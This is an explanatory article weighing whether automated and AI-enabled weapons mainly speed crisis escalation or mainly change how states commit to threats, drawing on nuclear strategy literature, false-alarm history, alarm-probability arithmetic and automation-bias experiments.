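# Whether automated strike systems speed up crises or change how states commit themselves

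## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

An automated strike system is a weapon, along with its sensors, software and communication links, in which a machine performs some step of an attack that a person would otherwise perform. The United States and the Soviet Union saw uses for such automation in their nuclear forces as early as the 1960s, mainly to detect incoming missiles sooner and pass on orders faster. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2010 mean machines can now take over more of these steps, in both nuclear and conventional forces. Scholars of nuclear strategy disagree about how this affects confrontations between armed states.

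One claim, the speed account, is that automation raises the chance that a crisis escalates, from peace to war or from conventional to nuclear war, before people can stop it. It would be false if crises between highly automated forces escalated no more often than other crises, or if automation mostly gave leaders extra minutes to think.

The rival claim is that automation mainly changes which threats and promises bind the states that make them, and how far other states believe them. A commitment here is an arrangement that penalizes or prevents a later change of course. On this view, automation changes the commitment structure: who is bound, to do what, on what trigger, who can revoke the commitment, and what rivals can observe. This commitment account would be false if governments gave a threat the same weight whether a president or a computer would act on it, or if automation's effect on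 commitment were real but small compared with its effect on speed.

The speed account has a recognisable literature, and Altmann and Sauer (2017) give an early statement of it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. The commitment account has no settled name or school. Its ideas are spread across work on tying hands (making a threat believable by raising the cost of backing down, or removing the choice), signalling (actions that show a rival what a state intends) and delegation (passing a decision to a subordinate or a machine). Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) give the fullest version in *Delegating Destruction*, where they argue that a nuclear threat is more believable when an automated launch system controls it than when a leader does. They also call such a system extremely dangerous, so a reader can accept both accounts. The accounts conflict over which effect is the main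 one.

Schwartz and Horowitz divide earlier writers into "optimists," who expect nuclear automation to strengthen stability, and "pessimists," who expect it to weaken stability. This division is separate from the dispute over speed and commitment, since a pessimist could fear automated forces either because they move too fast or because they make nuclear blackmail work.

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) reports that nuclear specialists began studying AI in growing numbers from 2017. Altmann and Sauer's article appeared in the journal *Survival* that year, and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the *Texas National Security Review* published early studies in 2018. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) then held workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York. Governments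 have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but those talks concentrate on humanitarian harm in armed conflict and largely pass over crises between nuclear powers. The debate continued in January 2026 with *Delegating Destruction*, published in the journal *International Organization*. A few months later, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) judged that militaries had brought AI into nuclear forces too recently for the evidence to settle its effect on stability.

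### Stability, threats and escalation

Much of the dispute is about strategic stability, a phrase that writers use in more than one sense. In the narrow sense, it means that no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first. Two rivals that cannot find each other's missile submarines are stable in this sense, however bitter their quarrel, because the victim of a first strike could still strike back. In the broad sense, it means the absence of war between nuclear-armed states. The Kargil War of 1999, which began when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, was a failure of stability in the broad sense. It was also a failure in the narrow sense only if either government felt pressed to use nuclear weapons first.

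Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, takes these two senses from Edward Warner, an American official at the New START arms talks. Warner's narrow sense also requires that neither side has an incentive to build up its nuclear force. He recorded a third, looser sense as well, peaceful and harmonious relations in general. Acton complains that without an agreed definition, people arguing about missile defence or precision weapons talk past each other. Automation can cause the same confusion, because a launch system could deter a rival from a conventional invasion, which adds to stability in the broad sense, while making both sides more afraid of a sudden nuclear attack, which reduces it in the narrow sense.

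Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first once a confrontation has begun. Suppose two states each keep a handful of missiles at known sites. In a tense week, each may fear losing its missiles if it waits, and may suspect that the other has the same fear, so the crisis is unstable. The economist Thomas Schelling set out this logic at length in 1960, and Acton builds his own definition on it. Acton distinguishes crisis stability from first-strike stability, which depends only on features of the hardware, such as missile accuracy and silo hardness. Analysts could model these features, but not easily the panic, bad advice or garbled messages that might also lead a government to attack.

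Altmann and Sauer use a different definition, written in 1985 by the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress. It classes weapons as destabilising if they add significant incentives to start a nuclear attack in a crisis, and particularly to attack before there is much time to collect reliable information. Haste is thus part of the definition. Acton's definition rests on the fear that the other side is about to strike, so under it faster machines damage crisis stability only if they add to that fear. Some of the disagreement about speed therefore comes from the difference in definitions.

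Both definitions depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A submarine on patrol has it if it can still fire after missiles have destroyed its home port. Schelling called a nuclear balance stable only when neither side could strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) adopt this test in *A Stable Nuclear Future*. Governments' beliefs about this ability matter too. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a rival's investment in AI could make a government doubt its future second-strike capability before anyone has deployed a working system.

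The commitment account relies on a distinction between two kinds of threat. Deterrence is a threat meant to prevent an action, as when a state warns its neighbour that it will meet an invasion with force. Compellence is a threat meant to force an action, as when the state tells a neighbour whose troops have already crossed the border to withdraw them or face attack. Scholars generally think compellence is harder, partly because the target has to give way publicly. The two can be hard to tell apart. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if the other members of NATO, the Western military alliance, come to Estonia's aid. The threat could serve to deter the allies from intervening or to compel them to back down from a treaty promise they have already made.

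Credibility is the target's estimate of how likely the other side is to carry out a threat or keep a promise. A nuclear threat over fishing rights would have almost no credibility. But a threat can work at low credibility if the harm is large enough. A government that puts the chance of a nuclear strike at one in twenty may still decide that a distant ally is not worth the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore measure whether a threat is credible separately from whether it works. In their survey experiments, they ask people how likely Russia is to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses its red line, and then whether they would support crossing it.

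Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows more violent although neither side intended it to. For example, one state might use a cyberattack to disable a satellite that serves its enemy's conventional forces, unaware that the enemy's nuclear forces also rely on it and that the enemy will respond as if its deterrent were under attack. SIPRI (2025) distinguishes this from deliberate escalation and from accidental escalation, which is caused by a mistaken or unauthorised act. Horowitz and colleagues similarly say that in an accident the state did not intend the act, while in inadvertent escalation it intended the act but did not know that it crossed a rival's red line. Acts by machines are hard to classify this way because a program can follow its instructions exactly, without malfunctioning, and still do something that its designers did not foresee and nobody chose.

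### What a machine can take over

Boulanin and colleagues sort the possible uses of AI in nuclear deterrence into early warning and surveillance, command and control, delivery, and non-nuclear operations. Nuclear command and control comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state detects an attack and decides on and orders nuclear use. This category covers both AI that advises a leader and AI that replaces one. These uses are very different, so a finer division is more useful.

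| Function | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Detects signs of an attack and reports them | Satellites and radars that watch for missile launches |
| Target finding | Locates and tracks enemy forces | Drones that search for mobile missile launchers |
| Decision advice | Combines information, makes predictions or recommends a response | Software that looks for preparations for a nuclear attack |
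| Launch authority | Gives the order to strike | The Russian launch system in the Estonia scenario |
| Weapon guidance | Steers a weapon after its release | Navigation software in a cruise missile |
| Crewless delivery | Carries the weapon with nobody aboard | Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater vehicle |

The word "automated" conveys little by itself, as the American nuclear force of the Cold War shows. Machines processed warning data and helped with missile targeting, missile guidance and the refuelling of bombers in flight. Once a person had activated it, another system automatically delivered the launch order to commanders in the field. People still decided whether to launch nuclear weapons. The imaginary Russian system in the Estonia scenario could use much the same kind of sensors, but a warning from them starts a launch, whereas in the American force it started a conference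 of officers.

The two accounts therefore draw on different rows of the table. The speed account is about warning, target finding and advice, which affect how much leaders know and how long they have to act on it. The core case for the commitment account is launch authority, because only launch authority settles in advance what will happen if a rival crosses a line.

Conventional forces belong in both discussions because militaries often use the same equipment for conventional and nuclear tasks. According to SIPRI, American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires short-range missiles that may carry either kind of warhead. An automated system with no nuclear role can still find, track or hit something a nuclear force depends on.

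### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

Engineers can automate any of these functions with fixed rules or machine learning. Fixed rules take the form "if this happens, do that". Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after a strike on the leadership, used such a rule. In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from patterns in a large set of examples.

Rule-based systems are predictable to anyone who knows the rules, and airliners have used them for decades. Horowitz and colleagues add that these systems often perform badly in situations the rules did not anticipate. Learned systems can pick out patterns that no programmer could write down, such as the outline of a camouflaged launcher, but even their makers may be unable to explain a given output, and an adversary can sometimes fool them with doctored inputs. Nuclear warning poses a special problem for learned systems because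 there is no large record of nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train them on simulated attacks, as Horowitz observes.

Neither account depends on the most advanced AI. According to Boulanin and colleagues, relatively traditional rule-based programs would be enough to automate nuclear command and control further. This matters most for the commitment account, because a state that wanted to bind itself to retaliate would need only a trigger and a connection to the weapons, which it could have built with the computers of the 1980s. Newer AI may make a state's claim to have built such a system easier to believe, and may make the system's behaviour harder to foresee.

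### Who can still stop it

A system's autonomy depends on how much is left to a person rather than on its sophistication, so a simple rule may fire a weapon unaided while a complex learned program only gives advice. In some systems a human must approve each attack, which military writers call having a human "in the loop". In others the machine proceeds unless a human "on the loop" intervenes. In the rest, nobody supervises the machine once it is running. Altmann and Sauer report that some ship-borne and ground-based defences already have an unsupervised setting, because incoming missiles or mortar shells can leave too little time for a human to react.

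These categories describe people's formal powers, which can differ from the control they have in practice. American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles in Iraq in 2003 had the final say over firing, yet they shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting false signals from their automated radars. A veto is an even weaker form of control, because it works only if there is enough time to use it.

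Official language blurs the categories further. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition expressly includes operator-supervised weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a commentary published while an update of the directive was pending in 2026, says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems. This confusion is serious for the commitment account because "autonomous" covers both strikes that an operator can call off and strikes that nobody can. A rival may still hope to talk the government out of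 a strike that an operator can call off, but bargaining after the trigger is otherwise useless.

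## The argument that machine speed makes crises escalate

According to the speed account, automated forces leave people too little time to use even a veto. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Automated forces act faster than people can review their actions.
2. Fast forces reward whichever side moves first.
3. Each side knows this, so each hands more decisions to machines.
4. The opposing machines interact in ways that neither side has tested.
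5. A small incident can therefore grow before anyone intervenes.

Altmann and Sauer make most of these claims. They imagine a severe political crisis in which two states have deployed swarms close to each other. A swarm is a large group of drones that coordinate their own movements, like the 103 small Perdix drones the Pentagon demonstrated in October 2016. Each side's software must react to signs of an attack within a split second, by evading or perhaps shooting back, because a swarm that waits may be lost. Fighting could start because the software mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame.

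Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, calls escalation at machine speed a "flash war". Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to nuclear forces. Horowitz examined the argument in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk, separates two features of autonomous weapons: greater operating speed and less human control over battlefield choices. The argument about escalation depends on both. A naval mine acts without human control but not quickly, while a ship's defensive gun may fire faster than any person could aim and still have a crew that can switch it off.

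### Acting faster than people can review

Altmann and Sauer think people could keep making decisions wherever a military has a few seconds to communicate and a few minutes to think. In many combat situations it would not have that time, so software would have to decide. Software already does this in a narrow area, the unsupervised settings of air and missile defences, which militaries have had since the 1980s.

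Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he expects this area to widen over several decades until swarms fight along an entire front. Commanders, like coaches on the sidelines, would then be able to change the general instructions but not intervene in a particular exchange. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human control a "battlefield singularity".

One objection is that faster software doesn't make missiles or ships travel faster. If a fleet needs a week to reach a battle, picking targets in a second instead of a minute barely changes how long governments have to negotiate. Luisa Rodriguez, summarizing her interview with Scharre, says that logistics limit physical warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed.

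The objection narrows the premise considerably, but two kinds of case remain. In the first, forces already within range of each other have little distance to cover, which is why Altmann and Sauer place their swarms side by side. Johnson has similar worries about the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, where he expects Chinese missiles with more autonomy to make accidents more likely in close encounters. In the second, a fast exchange could set off a slow one. Suppose two states' cyber defences attack each other's networks for ten seconds and disable part of a nuclear command system. The victim's leaders may then have a day to think, but they will spend it wondering whether a nuclear strike is coming.

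### The advantage of moving first

Altmann and Sauer give three reasons why drone swarms would tempt a government to attack first. No crews are at risk, so an attack carries less political danger at home. The drones can be cheap and disposable. And a swarm is hard to stop because it can attack from many directions at once. They accept that none of these would change military decisions much by itself, but argue that the combination would. Only the third reason has much to do with speed, and it depends just as much on the number of drones.

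Johnson argues that fast AI could put the defender at a distinct disadvantage and so add to the incentive to strike first. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz told a 2018 seminar that fighting at machine speed can let a country win faster but also make it lose faster. A government that fears a quick defeat has more reason to act before its rival does.

*When Speed Kills* also contains a reason for doubt. According to Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, a review of the journal issue in which it appeared, Horowitz argues that speed could encourage first strikes but that uncertainty could discourage them. A government might not trust its own autonomous weapons to work, and would not know how its rival's weapons were programmed to respond. If an attack could bring anything from no response to an immediate full-strength counter-attack, waiting looks better. In this argument, uncertainty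 deters a deliberate attack but also makes the course of an accidental clash harder to predict.

Other articles in the same issue suggest that the advantage of moving first depends on choices about design and investment. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used a formal model to study how attackers and defenders fare as both sides build up their forces. They found that a build-up in cyber conflict is likely to help attackers at first and defenders later, and that drone swarms could follow the same pattern. If they do, the danger that Altmann and Sauer describe might be mostly limited to the early years of swarm warfare. Jacquelyn Schneider argued that a crisis is particularly unstable when a military depends on a centralised information system that its enemy can attack. More diffuse networks should make crises more stable. If she is right, a military could reduce the temptation to strike first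 without slowing its weapons.

### The pressure to delegate

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in March 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But it might face a competitor more willing to delegate, he said, and would then have to decide how to compete. Scharre recalls Work asking how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Scharre compares the pressure to the one that high-frequency trading created in financial markets, and calls the possible result an arms race in speed.

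The premise requires only that each side believes the other's quicker reactions would beat it. There need not be an arms race in the usual sense of rapidly growing arsenals and budgets. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre denies that such a race exists, and in the interview he put AI at about one percent of the US defence budget. He still warns in the article that competition could speed up warfare, weaken human control and lead militaries to cut corners on testing.

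Horowitz doubts that this belief will overcome the habits of military organisations. He argues that commanders want weapons that work and that they control, and that leaders usually try to keep their options open as a conflict escalates. The American military has also been slower to adopt AI because it is difficult to validate in critical systems. Johnson agrees that commanders should in theory resist giving machines too much authority, especially over nuclear weapons, but thinks fear of falling behind might overwhelm their caution. Scharre finds plenty of scepticism among American officers too, though he expects battlefield results to settle the matter.

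The history of ship and air defence gives sceptics some support. Militaries have owned automated defence systems for decades but, by Scharre's account, have not widely used the automatic modes in conflicts. This is weak evidence about the future, however, because few of those conflicts involved an enemy with machines fast enough to let it exploit the delay of leaving decisions to humans.

### Untested interactions and the flash crash

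A military can test its own machines against each other but not against the enemy's, because the enemy keeps its software secret and may change it shortly before a war. Altmann and Sauer add that nobody could work out every possible outcome in advance anyway. They also limit the claim to cases where both sides have autonomous weapons, since the escalation they describe requires two sets of algorithms reacting to each other.

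No war of this kind has happened, so people who make this argument use examples from commerce. In April 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other's prices. One of the sellers eventually noticed and stepped in. Nobody had bought the book, so there was no damage.

The more serious example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share indices and the share prices of important companies suddenly collapsed. Computerised high-frequency trading played an essential part. Circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast, stopped the slide. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania notes that markets later introduced breakers for individual stocks, and recommends that militaries learn from this. Scharre's term "flash war" comes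 from the comparison with the flash crash.

The crash is good evidence for the premise about untested interactions. Competing firms had built their programs in secret, and together the programs caused a collapse that no firm had planned. The collapse did not depend on any program malfunctioning. Rival militaries would also field secret software that they could not test together.

The crash is a much weaker guide to how likely a flash war is. Trading programs trade all day, whereas weapons in a crisis spend nearly all their time not firing. A military can make holding fire the default, and a cascade can begin only if both sides have authorised their machines to shoot back. Sell orders also take very few resources to send and arrive almost at once. Drones take time to travel and eventually run out, so a battle between swarms has a natural limit that a run of sell orders lacks. The comparison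 fits cyberattacks better, since they also take few resources to repeat and arrive almost at once.

If a flash war did begin, though, it would probably be harder to stop than a flash crash and would do more lasting harm. Share prices recovered most of their losses on the day of the flash crash, but the loss of a ship would be permanent. The exchanges could halt trading because every trader was subject to their rules. Altmann and Sauer point out that international politics has no such authority, and a commentary from CNAS (2018), the American think tank where Scharre works, makes the same contrast between markets and battlefields. Two governments could agree in advance on a way to pause their machines, but each would have to trust the other to pause during what looked like an attack. According to Altmann and Sauer, markets also have small crashes and interventions every day, so regulators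 get regular practice, while militaries might get their first experience in a war.

### From an incident to a war

If two swarms of machines destroyed each other in a runaway exchange, that would still not be a war, because governments would have to decide whether to send more forces, and they might well decide to stop. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident. They write that accidents have raised tensions between states many times without leading to escalation.

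Altmann and Sauer attribute part of this record to the time people had to check warnings. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false signs of nuclear attack, including one caused by magnetic training tapes that someone had mistakenly fed into a warning system. Officers could double-check because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. If machines removed that time, the good record would no longer be much of a guide to future crises.

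In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, Talmadge (2019) examined three Cold War cases to see whether new technology drives the escalation of wars that would otherwise have stayed limited. Her findings largely cast doubt on the idea. Technology was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely enough to cause it. More often it was an intervening variable that strengthened or sped up pressure from political aims and military strategy.

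One of her cases is MC 48, a 1954 NATO strategy. *The People Behind the Guns*, a South Asian Voices commentary on her article, describes how MC 48 relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation when the alliance's technology for carrying it out was still rudimentary. By the time the technology had improved enough to make the plan feasible in theory, policymakers were becoming more cautious about escalation. If new weapons had been driving policy, the threats should have become bolder as the weapons improved. In 2021, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig also gave politics precedence over technology in explaining nuclear stability.

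The same commentary applies Talmadge's argument to South Asia and finds that it mostly holds. Pakistan's 1999 operation in Kargil followed an old plan and served aims in Kashmir that predated the country's nuclear weapons. But the commentary also argues that Cold War evidence may understate the role of technology there, because India and Pakistan are neighbours of unequal strength that often clash along contested borders. A new weapon that seems to favour the first mover could therefore cause more alarm between them than such weapons did between Washington and Moscow.

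Talmadge's evidence undermines any claim that machines start wars that governments have no political reason to fight, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that automation makes existing quarrels more likely to escalate. Automation could do that even if every crisis began with politics, and Talmadge herself accepts that technology can accelerate escalation. Johnson takes a similar view, calling AI a multiplier of trends toward faster warfare that would probably have occurred without it. Talmadge's cases also come from a period when people decided whether to escalate, so they cannot show what happens once governments let machines return fire. The closest substitute for cases of that kind is the crisis game, in which RAND and other institutes have had people play the governments.

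### From conventional defeat to nuclear launch

In Horowitz's version of the argument, faster conventional warfare can make a crisis escalate even if no machine controls nuclear weapons. A government may fear that AI-enabled forces could defeat it, or kill its leaders, before it has made a reasoned decision about nuclear use. Two ways of organising its nuclear forces would then look more attractive.

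Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads arrive. Under pre-delegation, leaders authorise lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions. Both policies protect a state's ability to retaliate, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war under launch on warning, as could an isolated officer's misjudgement under pre-delegation. Johnson adds that pressure from AI-enabled conventional forces could lead states to abandon their pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, and could even lead them to strike first in a crisis.

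Pre-delegation also changes how a state is committed, because it changes who can order a launch and who would have to be persuaded to hold back. At this step, the speed account depends partly on the same mechanism that the commitment account emphasises. But the government is delegating to save time, and may not want to make a threat. It might even keep the arrangement secret, in which case its rival would face a greater danger without being deterred by it.

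A conventional war could still involve nuclear forces, because some equipment serves both conventional and nuclear forces. China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on such equipment to weaken the enemy's conventional operations, according to Acton (2018). Automation could help militaries find and hit these targets earlier in a war.

Horowitz sets out how those who think the risk is exaggerated might reply. Nuclear war plans already deal with conventional defeat, since that is one of the main situations in which a state might use nuclear weapons, so planners have had to allow for stress and short deadlines. A country could also lose its army in a few days and still have missile submarines at sea, so rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He concedes that shared command systems complicate this reply. It is also less convincing for a state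 that expects to lose its nuclear weapons along with the battle than for one that is confident in its second-strike capability.

### How much time a leader has

For a government that intends to launch before enemy missiles arrive, the time available for a decision can be written as a subtraction:

decision time = flight time − (detection time + confirmation time + execution time)

Detection is the time sensors need to notice a launch, confirmation is the time to check that it is real, and execution is the time to send the order and fire. The table shows how the result changes. The numbers are illustrative, though both flight times fall within the 10 to 30 minutes that Altmann and Sauer give for ballistic missiles.

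| Case | Flight | Detection | Confirmation | Execution | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long flight, slow processing | 30 min | 3 min | 7 min | 5 min | 15 min |
| Long flight, fast processing | 30 min | 1 min | 3 min | 5 min | 21 min |
| Short flight, fast processing | 12 min | 1 min | 3 min | 5 min | 3 min |
| Short flight, slow processing | 12 min | 3 min | 7 min | 5 min | None (3 min too late) |

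Faster processing saves six minutes regardless of the missiles' flight time. Suppose a country automates its warning system in the same years that its rival moves missiles closer. Its leaders' decision time falls from 15 minutes to three. An observer could easily blame the automation, but the closer missiles caused the loss, and without automation the leaders would have had no time at all.

Automation can also contribute to the loss of decision time. Johnson reports that China and Russia are among the states developing machine-learning control systems for hypersonic glide vehicles, which are manoeuvrable weapons that fly too fast for a person to control by hand. He expects these weapons to leave less time for decisions. One country's automation might therefore take away the time that another country had gained from its own.

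Horowitz's main reply to the speed account is that faster detection can "buy back" time. He relates this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate thought. Time pressure pushes leaders toward quick judgement, so a few more minutes could improve their decisions. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz called the idea that AI could strengthen stability by far the minority view. But some people who worry about faster weapons still support faster warning. Scharre, for example, told 80,000 Hours that there was a legitimate case for using automation to give nuclear decision-makers more time and more reliable information.

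The saved minutes may be less valuable than they appear. In the example, four of the six come from shortening confirmation, the stage at which people catch false alarms. A three-minute check is an improvement only if it catches as many errors as the seven-minute one. It may catch fewer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence.

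Governments also choose how to use the time saved. They could give the leader longer to decide, or they could adopt launch on warning where it had been impractical. Johnson sees both possibilities in China. Better early warning might make Beijing more confident that its forces would survive an attack. It might also let China's leaders see an incoming American weapon earlier without knowing its target or whether it was nuclear. This would matter more if China planned to launch before impact.

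A government willing to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards does not face the deadline in the table. Its leaders could wait for the first explosion, or until the next day, if enough of their weapons and communications survived. Scharre notes that the United States and Russia have built arsenals meant to survive a first strike, but that such a strike could still put either country at a severe disadvantage, so both have a reason to launch on warning.

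## False alarms and misplaced trust in machines

Bad information is a separate danger from speed. A warning system that took an hour to reach a wrong conclusion could still start a nuclear war if the government believed it. A very fast system with the same faults would do little harm if its operators treated every alarm as a probable malfunction. Extra minutes help a leader only if the warning is correct or somebody uses them to discover that it is wrong. Because time pressure makes errors harder to catch but does not create them, the history of false alarms is not, by itself, evidence for the speed account.

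A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or fail to report one that is (a false negative). With any given sensor, designers have to trade one error against the other, because a system that raises the alarm on weaker signs will miss fewer attacks but produce more false alarms. If the system only gives advice, a false alarm does no damage unless somebody believes it, but giving the system launch authority removes that safeguard.

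### The Petrov incident

In 1983 the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the watch officer responsible for alerting the leadership. According to Horowitz and colleagues, a siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch", and the report carried the system's highest confidence level. Petrov later said that he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

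Oko used no machine learning, as Horowitz points out, so the incident illustrates a risk of computerised warning in general. He also writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine, though this is hard to establish because the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide to launch. The incident shows that a machine can give a false warning a high confidence rating, and that one sceptical officer can stop the warning from going further. Horowitz worries that governments with AI warning systems might employ fewer such officers, or that a future officer in Petrov's position would leave the judgement to the software.

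In 1979, a training tape set off a false alarm of an attack, one of the Cold War examples that Altmann and Sauer use. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI program combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have declared the attack real. Better pattern recognition would not have helped, because a realistic training tape reproduces the data that sensors would collect in a real attack. A person had to look beyond the data, for instance by contacting the radar stations directly.

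### What an alarm is worth

Petrov's even odds may have been generous to the machine. How likely an alarm is to be real depends on how rare attacks are as well as on how well the system works. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a system repeatedly checks for an attack and that one is under way in 1 of every 100,000 checks. The system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the checks when there is no attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives:

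P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

Ten million checks would include 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. The remaining 9,999,900 checks would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real.

Changing one number at a time shows what would make an alarm more believable.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
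|---|---|
| No change | 1% |
| Detection rate rises from 99% to 100% | 1% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 9% |
| An attack is under way in 1 of every 1,000 checks | 50% |
| A second, independent system of the same quality also reports an attack | 91% |

Reducing false alarms makes each alarm much more credible, while improving detection makes almost no difference. The fourth row could describe a severe crisis, in which an attack is more likely to begin with and the same alarm deserves more belief. Officials have to judge that initial likelihood themselves because no sensor measures it, and a government that exaggerates its rival's hostility will trust every alarm too much.

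The last row shows why militaries want confirmation from a second type of sensor. This confirmation is reliable only if the two systems fail for unrelated reasons, and a tape that simulates the output of every sensor at once would produce a false confirmation. Software that merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment could cause a similar problem, because an officer might not be able to tell whether two sensors had agreed or one fault had affected both.

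### Why learned warning systems are hard to test

Engineers would struggle to measure how often a warning system that uses machine learning raises false alarms or misses attacks. The lack of real attacks makes such a system hard to test as well as to train. A system that detects 99% of simulated attacks might be much less likely to detect a real one, because simulations include only what their designers expect an enemy to do.

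False alarms are easier to study because every day without an attack is a test, but it takes many tests to show that they are rare. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a system that gets through 1,000 independent tests without a false alarm could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%, three times the rate in the example.

Engineers have much better data on launches than on attacks, because states regularly test missiles. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes how software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles. But Agahi notes that judging whether a launch is part of an attack depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

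An adversary might also spoof the system with doctored inputs or tamper with the examples it learns from, which is called data poisoning. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that training a program on deceptive inputs offers some protection against spoofing, but that nobody had found a full solution. A third party could also fake an attack by the state that the system is watching, to draw the two rivals into a war.

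Even without interference, a machine-learning system can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data. A rival might introduce a new missile or change the pattern of its exercises, and Horowitz warns that errors then become hard to predict. Lin adds that people can recognise a bad output only if they can find out the truth independently, which a watch officer cannot do in the first minutes of an alarm.

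### How readily people defer to machines

Army investigators who studied the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among the crews, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Experiments can better show how common such trust is. In one early study, which Horowitz cites, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. These participants did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag (errors of omission) and followed its bad advice when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it (errors of commission).

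Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI program and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

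The main measure was how often people switched their answer after receiving advice. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

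These differences are modest, and the 16% figure rests on limited data because few participants scored near the top of the scale for AI background. The switching rate also includes people who accepted good advice as well as bad, so a high rate is not necessarily a sign of overtrust. Another result is better evidence that experience improves judgement. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

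Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated good advice from bad. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, the same task as in the earlier survey and compared them with 702 of its participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

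| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted estimates allow for differences in age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge and opinions of AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They were no more willing to accept correct advice. The last row probably exaggerates how much both groups distrusted the AI, because it appears to include people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues describe these trials as ones in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but the public's total of 1,592 trials is about what all the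 easier rounds with AI advice would produce (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% is roughly 1,580).

Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training explains the cadets' advantage but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited completed the survey, and the public had taken it three years earlier, when AI was less familiar. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

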